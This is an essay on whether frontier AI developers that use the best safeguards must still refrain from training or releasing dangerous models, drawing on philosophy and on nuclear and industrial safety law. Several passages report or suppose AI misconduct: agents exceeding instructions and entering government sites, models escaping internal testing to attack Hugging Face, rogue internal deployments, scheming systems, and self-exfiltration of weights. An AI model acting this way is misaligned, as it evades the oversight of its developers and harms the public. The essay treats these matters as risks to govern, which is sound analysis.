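# Whether a duty to use state-of-the-art AI safeguards implies a duty not to build or deploy

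## The question and the background it needs

A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may take every known precaution and still find that its newest model is too dangerous. Has it then done all that it owes to other people, or must it also hold the model back? This question in AI ethics and law concerns two duties. The first is to use the best safeguards available. The second is to refrain, which can mean not training a model, not using it inside the company, or not releasing it. The dispute is over whether a company that has the first duty can also have the second.

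OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came close to this position in September 2026. It had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions and in some cases entered government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the company paused the training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The next week it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that companies do not yet have adequate safeguards for controlling the most capable systems. OpenAI was waiting for safeguards that it hoped to build, and the question is harder for a developer that has no prospect of further safeguards.

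An AI model of this kind is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Because the frontier keeps moving, regulators have used the amount of computation that goes into training as a measurable proxy for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Two models on the same side of that threshold can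 still differ greatly in what they can do.

### Where a developer can hold back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to write, puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main training run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Cheaper rounds of training then shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. After that, engineers connect the model to other software, such as search tools and filters, and deploy it. A developer can hold back at four points in this process.

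The most complete way to hold back is not to train the model, because nobody can misuse or steal weights that do not exist. But the developer has to make that decision knowing little about what the model could do, since some capabilities emerge unpredictably and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In practice, a developer may start training, test the model at intervals, and stop if the results are bad.

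Once a model exists, the company can use it in-house, for example to write code or run the experiments that lead to its successor. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders see little of it. A model that the company keeps off the market can still harm people elsewhere. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. They had escaped from internal testing, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

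Most people use a frontier model as a service. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Because every request passes through these machines, the developer can filter requests, close the accounts of people who abuse the model, and fix a faulty safeguard for all users at once. The developer can also start with a small group of users and widen access as it learns more, or withdraw the model altogether.

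Releasing the weights gives up that control permanently. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it. This benefits researchers without large budgets, who can study the model, and people who want to adapt it to languages that big companies neglect. But a user with bad intentions can also train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A filter that works well on a service may therefore offer little protection once the weights are released.

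A developer can hold back at several of these points at once. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had both paused general releases and limited its own use of a frontier model.

### The dangers

Developers largely agree on which dangers deserve the most attention. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Theft of a model's weights deserves the same attention because it can lead to any of these dangers.

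Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm. One fear is that a model could give novices the expertise they lack to build biological weapons. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is uncertain how much this help would raise the actual risk. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill. Testing directly whether a model helps people build these weapons might break weapons treaties, so researchers often measure how much it helps with harmless tasks instead. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models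 for 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions.

Someone who stole a model's weights would gain the same powers with less reason to be careful, because they would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that a company does. They could also remove the safeguards. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that both companies stand at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers.

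Loss of control is the most disputed danger. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think the whole scenario is implausible. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. The tendency could come from misalignment, where a model's goals conflict with what its developers intended. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. The attack on Hugging Face seven months later makes that judgement seem out of date, though it was not loss of control in their sense, because the victim noticed and OpenAI identified its own models as the source within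 days.

Some of this danger exists before a model is released. Outsiders can misuse a model only after the developer gives them access or someone steals it. But a model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist, and it can act against its developer's wishes during testing. A company that builds a model without releasing it therefore avoids most of the misuse risk but does much less to reduce the risks of theft and loss of control.

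A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Filters and customer identity checks guard against misuse, security measures protect the weights, and alignment training and monitoring are meant to keep the model's own behaviour within bounds. None of these is complete, and users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers therefore combine safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. This helps a good deal, but some risk remains, called residual risk.

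### Safety frameworks

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The "then" is usually a list of stronger safeguards. The developer tests the model, adds the safeguards if the model has reached the threshold, and then judges the residual risk. Some developers also use the result to decide at which stage to stop. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of Meta's framework, the company may release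 a model of "moderate" risk with suitable safeguards, does not release one of "high" risk, and stops development if the risk is "critical".

The stronger safeguards may not exist yet, or may not work well enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, every framework at the time included a commitment that the developer would then take appropriate action, such as restricting further development and public release, until it had effective safeguards.

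All of this presupposes that some level of risk is low enough. That level cannot be zero, because nobody can reduce risk that far, as Anthropic's chief executive Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the aim as keeping risks "within tolerable levels". AI developers seldom put a number on what is tolerable, although aviation and nuclear power do. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that in safety-critical industries a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. For frontier AI, the risk owner is in practice usually the developer, which also stands to profit from going ahead.

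### A worked case

Suppose that a model without safeguards has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that the best known safeguards reduce the chance to 1%, and that the level judged acceptable is 0.1%. These figures are illustrative. Nobody can yet measure such chances precisely, and a real developer would be working with rough, disputed ranges.

The safeguards in this case remove 80% of the original risk, but the remaining 1% risk is ten times the acceptable level of 0.1%. To reach that level, they would have to remove 98% of the original risk. The difference matters more as developers release more models. If they released ten such models with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10% with a risk of 1% per model and about 1% with a risk of 0.1%.

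The 1% covers everything that could go wrong with the model, from training to release, so the effect of holding back depends on where the developer stops. If the developer never trains the model, it adds no risk of its own. If the developer trains the model and then locks it away, a thief or the model itself might still cause the catastrophe, so the risk is somewhere between zero and 1%. The case also assumes that no better safeguard exists today, though one might next year.

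One answer is that the developer has met its duty because it used the best safeguards anyone had. The opposing answer is that the developer must also hold the model back to meet its duty, because the risk is still above the acceptable level. Some developers reply that a careful company that stops alone merely gives the lead to less careful rivals.

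## Best available practice and adequate safety as two different duties

A best-practice duty requires a developer to apply the best safeguards known and available. An adequacy duty requires it to keep the risk from its model at or below an acceptable level, whatever safeguards exist. A developer that builds a model and applies the best available safeguards always meets the best-practice duty, but it meets the adequacy duty only if the remaining risk is no higher than the acceptable level.

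In the worked case, R is 1% and T is 0.1%. The table also includes another developer, whose weaker model has a 0.05% risk because the developer left out a cheap filter that would have reduced the risk to 0.01%.

| What the developer does | Risk | Best-practice duty | Adequacy duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without safeguards | 5% | Breached | Breached |
| Releases it with the best safeguards | 1% | Met | Breached |
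| Never trains it | None added | Met, as there is nothing to safeguard | Met |
| Releases the weaker model without the filter | 0.05% | Breached | Met |

A developer can meet either duty while breaching the other. Someone could also consistently accept the best-practice duty and reject the adequacy duty, on the view that a developer owes others its best efforts and society has to live with whatever risk remains.

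Real adequacy duties usually express T in words, such as "appropriately" in Amazon's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage. If Amazon's measures are "unable to appropriately mitigate the risks" of a model, the company promises not to deploy it until it has found and added safeguards that can.

### Premises that would close the gap

A duty to use the best available safeguards implies a duty not to build only if we add a premise. One possible premise is that the duty to use safeguards exists to limit risk. Developers install filters and guard model weights to protect people, and these measures have no value to those people apart from that protection. If the best filters leave too much risk, the developer has to protect people in some other way, which may mean not building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes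 a moral right that would support this view. Each person has a prima facie right (one that other considerations can override) not to be exposed to risk by others. Whether a developer has exposed someone to risk does not depend on how hard it tried to avoid doing so.

However, many duties are duties of effort. A surgeon who operates as well as anyone could has done nothing wrong if the patient dies. But the patient was already ill and agreed to the operation, while most people at risk from a frontier model never agreed to it and would not face that risk if nobody built the model. The developer's duty therefore looks more like a duty about risk than the surgeon's does. Even so, the premise is incomplete. It favours less risk over more but sets no limit, and someone who expects enormous benefits from the model might tolerate a 1% risk. The premise implies a duty to refrain in the worked case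 only if someone also defends a limit below 1%.

The other candidate is to count not building as one of the available safeguards. Because not building always leaves less risk than building, a duty to use the best safeguard would then forbid every model, including one with a one-in-a-billion chance of harm. A defender could answer that the best safeguard is the one that reduces risk most without too great a sacrifice, and that losing the model's benefits is a sacrifice. But then somebody has to judge when the risk is bad enough to justify that loss, which again means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

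The idea is more convincing for partial restraint. Giving a model only to a small group of trusted customers is both a safeguard in the ordinary sense and a form of restraint. A best-practice duty can therefore require a developer to narrow a release, even if it cannot require it to abandon the model.

### "Ought" implies "can"

Developers have an obvious objection to the adequacy duty. Nobody knows how to bring this model's risk down to 0.1%, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers call the underlying principle "ought implies can". Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version on which people have an obligation at a given time only if they then have both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it. The argument runs in three steps:

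- Anyone who has an obligation to do something has a reason to do it.
- People have reasons to do only what is a potential action of theirs.
- Something is a potential action only for a person with the ability and the opportunity to do it.

Ability here includes knowledge. People who do not know the rules of chess cannot play it, even though they can move the pieces. By this standard, no developer is obligated to run the model at a risk of 0.1%, because none knows how to do so.

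The adequacy duty, however, requires the developer either to bring the risk down to 0.1% or not to build, and the developer can fulfil it by not building. "Ought implies can" applies to omissions too. In the version that *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* discusses, people ought to refrain from something only if they can, and a company can refrain from starting a training run. Some philosophers reject the principle altogether, but that does not help the developer, whose objection depends on it.

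The developer might reply that it cannot stop, because investors would leave or rivals would overtake it. In this sense of "cannot", stopping is still possible but would badly hurt the developer. Vranas counts people as able to do something even when it would be unreasonable to expect it of them, for instance because they would die. Severe hardship may still be a good reason against a duty, but it must be weighed against the risk to other people, whereas real impossibility would rule out the duty regardless of that risk.

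Sometimes refraining really is impossible. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Vranas discusses a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 am but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. On Vranas's view, the obligation to marry her at 9 lapses once he can no longer get there, and new obligations replace it, beginning with an apology. He is still at fault, because he could have stayed off the plane. Similarly, a developer that has published dangerous weights may owe people a warning and help with defences, but they can blame it for the earlier choice to publish. A duty to refrain is of little use unless it applies while the developer can still choose not to publish.

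### If you build, build as safely as you can

People often state the best-practice duty as a conditional: if you build a frontier model, build it as safely as you can. This does not imply that building one is permissible as long as the developer does it safely.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that some obligations, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only when someone has done wrong or is going to. For example, if you have hurt a friend, you should apologise, but this does not make it permissible to hurt friends. We need these obligations because people do neglect their primary duties, and it still matters what they do next.

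Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations are surprisingly hard to reason about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out his puzzle in four statements:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

All four statements could be true together, but in the standard logic of obligation, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Logicians have responded by limiting when one can derive an unconditional duty from a conditional one.

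Forrester's 1984 example shows why there must be some limit on when a conditional duty becomes unconditional. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose he is going to kill her. If that fact alone made the duty unconditional, he would have a duty to kill her gently, which he cannot do without killing her. But he has no such duty, because he can still leave her alone. A common repair is to draw the unconditional conclusion only once nobody can prevent the condition from being met.

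The same fix applies to developers. Before training, a company can still decide not to build the model, so it cannot argue that its duty is to build it with the best safeguards because it is going to build it anyway. After training, the company can no longer make that choice, and it has an unconditional duty to guard the weights for as long as it keeps them, even if it should never have trained the model.

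The conditional duty includes a limited duty not to build, which applies to developers unwilling to use the best safeguards. The developer in the worked case uses them, so the conditional duty gives it no reason to stop.

Joe Horton's "all or nothing problem" (2017) concerns a similar duty, attached to an act that is itself optional. In the version given in *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an 'all or nothing' problem*, a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both at the same sacrifice. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one child, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Now suppose that you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong,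 it seems to follow that you ought to save neither. That is hard to believe, because a child you were willing to save would die.

Horton's answer is that your willingness to lose your arms changes your duty. Because you are willing to lose them to save one child, you ought to save both, and if you are not going to do that, you ought to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds an odd consequence. If two people both keep their arms and let the children die, Horton's view implies that the one who was willing to make the sacrifice has acted wrongly, while the one who was never willing has not.

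Pummer prefers to reject the inference from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you are not going to save both, save neither". Someone who is not going to save both children may save one or none. The inference does work in other cases, such as when someone who is not going to say something nice ought to say nothing rather than something nasty. It fails in the rescue case because saving one child is so much better than saving none.

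Horton's case helps explain how a developer can have no duty to build but a strict duty about how to build. Whether building is permissible at all depends on how it compares with doing nothing. Doing nothing leaves two children dead in the rescue but adds no risk in the worked case, where building with the best safeguards exposes other people to a 1% chance of catastrophe. On those facts, building looks more like the nasty remark than the rescue. But a developer that expects its model to cure diseases, or to protect people from a rival's more dangerous model, will see building as a rescue.

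This dispute is as much about facts as about morality, because it depends on whether people would be better off with the model than without it. Even if they would be, that alone does not make building it permissible. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, discusses how an act can be wrong despite being better than a permissible alternative, as when someone gives to a wasteful charity instead of giving nothing. The rescue case also differs from AI development in that the rescuer gives up their own arms, whereas a developer stands to profit while other people bear much of the risk.

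### Which act the duty to refrain forbids

A duty to refrain could forbid release, internal deployment or training. Forbidding release would prevent most misuse by outsiders, but would do much less to prevent theft or loss of control. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that employees can misuse an unreleased model in secret. An AI agent with unintended goals might also sabotage research inside the company or copy its own weights to outside machines, and something could go wrong even during training.

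METR also compares how easily a company can reverse a decision to deploy a model, use it internally, or train it. Withdrawing a model from public use ends misuse through the service, and stopping internal use ends the risks from that use. But stopping a training run leaves the risk that someone steals the weights it has already produced. METR therefore recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities and avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle.

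Internal deployment matters most for loss of control. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, describes one way control could be lost. A company uses AI systems to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers, without knowing that the systems are scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Those systems would then help develop their own successors.

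METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Companies could redact information and leave the exercise without public notice, so the findings may understate the risk. OpenAI's models escaped from internal testing that July, which is consistent with METR's forecast. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company suit misalignment risks better than an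 assessment of one model at its public release.

An adequacy duty forbids whichever steps would take the total risk over the limit, so the stage at which it applies depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose that the 1% in the worked case consists of 0.6% from misuse after release, 0.25% from internal use and 0.15% from theft for as long as the weights exist. Withholding release leaves a risk of 0.4%. Ending internal use as well leaves 0.15%, which is still above the limit, so the developer should not have trained the model. If misuse after release made up 0.95% instead, withholding release would leave 0.05%, and the company could use the model internally and stay within the limit. Amazon's promise covers only deployment, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company a score of 25% on whether it would put development on hold.

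A duty not to train is hard to apply in practice because the developer has to decide whether to train a model before it can test it. Vranas distinguishes objective obligations, which depend on the facts, from subjective ones, which depend on what someone is justified in believing. A developer with no evidence that its next model will be too dangerous has no subjective obligation to cancel it, but may acquire one halfway through training, when tests show what the model can do. A duty not to train is therefore of little use without a duty to forecast and to keep testing.

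### How much risk is acceptable

The adequacy duty sets a limit on risk above zero. In the worked case, a developer may release a model with a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is a serious risk by most standards. Some people nevertheless object that such a duty would forbid all risk, because if people have a right that others not kill them, perhaps they also have a right that others not raise their chance of dying at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk agrees that forbidding all risk would be absurd, since nobody could drive through a town where other people live, and society would be impossible.

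It is harder to say what the limit should be based on. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights, and noted that traditional theories of rights have no natural cut-off, since they treat even the theft of a penny as a violation. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* reports that the most common proposals for deadly risks put the limit at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are rare. These figures describe what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept.

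If the catastrophe in the worked case would kill one person in a hundred, chosen at random, a 1% chance of it gives each person roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. A 0.1% chance of it gives each person roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is at the lenient end of the common range. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the chance of it would have to be 1 in 100,000 or lower to meet the same limit.

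There are reasons to be stricter about catastrophes than these figures suggest. Many people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, although the first option has twice the expected number of deaths. Hansson also points out that the usual argument for going by averages depends on good and bad luck evening out over many similar events, such as road accidents, so it does not apply to something like a nuclear war.

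Hansson has suggested that imposing a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair exchange. I may expose you to the risks of my driving because you may expose me to the risks of yours, and we both benefit from a society with cars. Very few people will ever train a frontier model, so a fair exchange would instead require that the benefits of AI reach the people who bear the risk. A developer that relies on this argument has to show that this happens.

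### The problem of ignorance

One weakness of the best-practice duty is that it demands less of an industry that knows less. Suppose one industry has spent years on safety research and can reduce a certain risk to 0.1%, while another has done very little and can only reduce the same risk to 1%. Both meet the duty by using the best safeguards they have. The duty even gives companies a reason not to look for expensive safeguards, because once someone finds one, they all have to pay for it.

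Adding a duty to do research is only a partial remedy. Vranas opens with a student who goes to the cinema instead of writing a paper and, three minutes before the deadline, claims to have no obligation to meet it because it is now impossible. The professor complains that people could get rid of any obligation this way. The natural answer is that the student should have stayed at home the night before, and an industry that neglected safety research is at fault in the same way. But an industry can also do the research honestly and fail. It has then met its duties to do research and to use the best safeguards, and the risk is still 1%. An adequacy duty gives companies a better incentive, because they may build more dangerous models only after they have learned to control them.

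A developer may also wrongly believe that it has met the adequacy duty because it has not looked hard enough for risks. Hansson argues that this problem is general, since the smallest risks that science can detect are roughly 100 to 10,000 times as large as the risks that people commonly regard as acceptable. A model's risk may therefore be far above the limit even if the developer's tests find nothing. One response is to make the developer show that the risk is low enough, instead of waiting for others to show that it is too high. Hansson proposes using uncertainty factors to bridge the gap between detectable and acceptable risk. If the gap is a factor of 1,000, people should be exposed to no more than a thousandth of the smallest dose or level at which science could detect harm. Nobody yet knows how to calculate such a factor for an AI model.

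Developers can fairly answer that some safety knowledge comes only from use. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The air bags still injured people, and engineers made them much safer by studying real accidents. That is a good argument for releasing AI models whose failures would be small enough to learn from. But most of the air bag injuries were minor, while the worked case concerns a catastrophe.

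## How law treats hazards that the best precautions cannot make safe

Reactors, mines and chemical plants can remain dangerous even after their owners have taken every precaution they know how to take. Lawmakers and judges had to decide whether to allow such hazards long before frontier AI models existed. The law forbids some hazardous activities, allows others if the owner makes their best effort to prevent harm, and allows others on the condition that the owner pays for the harm they cause.

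### Refusing a licence

The clearest legal duty to refrain comes from a dispute over the SNR-300, a German nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, which can produce more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. An appeal court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act's criteria were precise enough for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act on 8 August 1978 (BVerfGE 49, 89).

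The Act allowed authorities to license a reactor only if the operator had taken the precautions against damage that were necessary under the "state of science and technology". In the abridged translation by Kommers (1997), *Kalkar Case 1*, the court compares this standard with two weaker ones found in other German laws. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, explains what each of them demands:

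- Under the "generally recognised rules of technology", operators must use methods that have proved themselves in practice.
- Under the "state of the art", operators must also use newer methods that are not yet common, provided that experiments have shown them to work.
- Under the "state of science and technology", operators must also take account of the latest scientific findings, including those of dissenting scientists.

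The recognised rules and the state of the art both describe what engineers can already do. But scientists can show that a precaution is necessary before any engineer knows how to build it. The court held that the authority must then refuse the licence, because the necessary precautions are not limited to what is technically feasible today. An operator could not defend itself by showing that its safeguards were the best in the world.

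The court still accepted some risk. It asked whether serious damage appeared "practically excluded" given the state of science and technology, and it held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm grows. It reasoned that demanding absolute certainty would mean ignoring the limits of human knowledge and banning almost every technology that needs state approval. In its view, all citizens have to bear the uncertainty beyond this threshold of "practical reason".

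The court gave no number for "practically excluded". Marburger wrote that danger might begin at a yearly accident probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million per plant, and that choosing among these figures required a value judgement. Marburger also doubted that cost could be as irrelevant as the court's wording suggested. Engineers can improve almost any safety standard with unlimited money, so a duty to provide the best possible protection would never end. On Marburger's reading, operators must avert a clear danger whatever the cost. Near the borderline, they may stop adding protection once an accident is improbable enough and further protection would cost far more than it is worth.

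Marburger nevertheless supported a duty to refrain, inferring from the German state's constitutional duty to protect life that the state may not permit novel technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable. This is one scholar's inference, but it does not depend on anything specific to nuclear power.

German courts rarely used the rule to stop a reactor. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) reports that they dismissed most lawsuits against nuclear plants, and that higher courts usually reversed the lower courts that had revoked a licence. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court ruled, in a case about a plant planned at Wyhl, that authorities must consider precautions even against risks known only from theory, so that incomplete knowledge does not leave gaps in protection. But in the same judgment it rejected as excessive a lower court's demand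 for a concrete mantle around the pressure vessel.

One successful lawsuit came too late to do much good. Courts struck down several permits for the nuclear plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, partly because the authorities had disregarded the risk of earthquakes. By then the operator had built and started the plant, and it threatened to claim compensation from the state government. The operator eventually agreed to give up the plant and the claim in return for permission to produce the plant's allotted electricity at its other reactors, which therefore ran longer.

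The Kalkar reactor never ran, although its permits survived the litigation and its owners finished building it, at a cost of about 7 billion marks. The state government, which had turned against plutonium technology, then refused the operating licence, and the project ended in 1991.

Meeting the standard does not give an operator a right to build. A legal opinion on reactor lifetimes from the Bavarian Environment Ministry reads the Kalkar decision as leaving parliament free to choose for or against nuclear power. If parliament chooses nuclear power, it must protect life and health. *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer from the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, quotes the court's passage on unavoidable uncertainty to support its claim that Germany may not ban nuclear power arbitrarily. But that passage explains why the state may license a technology that carries some risk,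 which does not establish a duty to license it.

An operator still has duties after it stops operating. In its *Judgment of 21 January 2021*, Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) applied the Act's licensing requirements to dismantling a reactor, to the extent that dismantling creates nuclear hazards of its own.

In 1976 California made a similar choice by statute, banning new nuclear plants until there was a federally approved way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The state won because it had defended the ban on economic grounds, arguing that without a disposal site, spent fuel might pile up and force plants to close. Only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so California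 could not have imposed the same ban for safety reasons.

### A ceiling on risk, and best effort below it

British safety law starts from the effort that can reasonably be expected of an owner or employer. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

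The Court of Appeal explained the words "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after part of a roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when its burden somewhat outweighs the risk. The court found against the Coal Board because it had not shown that the balance was in its favour.

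The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same test to employers generally, including to risks their work creates for the public, and leaves the burden of proof with the employer. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, suggested how large a disproportion is "gross" at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. It proposed that operators should spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. For the public, the factor was two where the risk was low and ten where it was high. An operator facing a high public risk would thus have to spend up to £10 million on a measure that prevented £1 million of expected harm.

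The European Commission thought the test too lenient and argued that employers should be liable unless the harm came from something exceptional or beyond their control. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case against the United Kingdom in 2007.

If the test stood alone, an employer could take every reasonably practicable precaution, leave people in great danger and still comply. HSE's answer is an upper limit on risk, which it first worked out for nuclear power stations and later extended to other industries. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents, traces the idea to a 1992 document that divided risks into three regions. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sets the boundaries by a person's yearly chance of death:

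- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.
- **Tolerable:** below those limits, provided that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in 1,000,000.

HSE would rule out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. This is an adequacy duty with a numerical limit, and a best-practice duty applies below that limit. However, HSE noted that even in the most hazardous industries, workers normally face a risk much lower than the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit is also guidance rather than statute, so a court would still ask what was reasonably practicable.

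The limits vary by hazard. The 1992 document, available from the nuclear regulator ONR, explains that people may accept some industrial risks more readily than others. For new nuclear power stations, it proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the general limit for the public.

HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the chance of it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The worked case, in which a 0.1% chance of catastrophe counts as acceptable, is more permissive. If the whole risk fell within one year, it would be five times HSE's limit. The catastrophe could also kill far more than 50 people.

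### Safety first, feasibility second

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on hazardous air pollutants that gave "an ample margin of safety" to public health. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, causes a rare liver cancer, and scientists could not identify any risk-free exposure. A literal reading of the Act seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed the industry. The EPA instead based its limits on what the best available technology could achieve.

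In *NRDC v EPA* (1987), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had to prohibit all emissions if it could not find a safe level above zero. The full federal appeals court in Washington, in an opinion by Judge Robert Bork, rejected this argument because "safe" does not mean free of risk. It also rejected the EPA's approach because the agency had based the limit on what technology could achieve without determining what was safe.

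The court required the EPA to proceed in two steps:

1. The agency decides what level of emissions is safe, looking only at health. It may not consider cost or technological feasibility.
2. It then decides how far below that level to set the limit, to provide an ample margin. Here it may consider cost and feasibility.

Industry could therefore cite feasibility to argue against a wider margin, but not to justify emissions above the safe level. If no technology could reach that level, the first step implied that the plants would have to close.

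The EPA put numbers on both steps in its 1989 rules for benzene. It presumed a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 acceptable for the most exposed person, and it aimed to keep as many people as possible below 1 in 1,000,000. Spread over 70 years, 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which makes the EPA's ceiling roughly 70 times stricter than HSE's general limit for the public. The comparison is rough because the EPA counted cancers from one kind of source, while HSE counts deaths.

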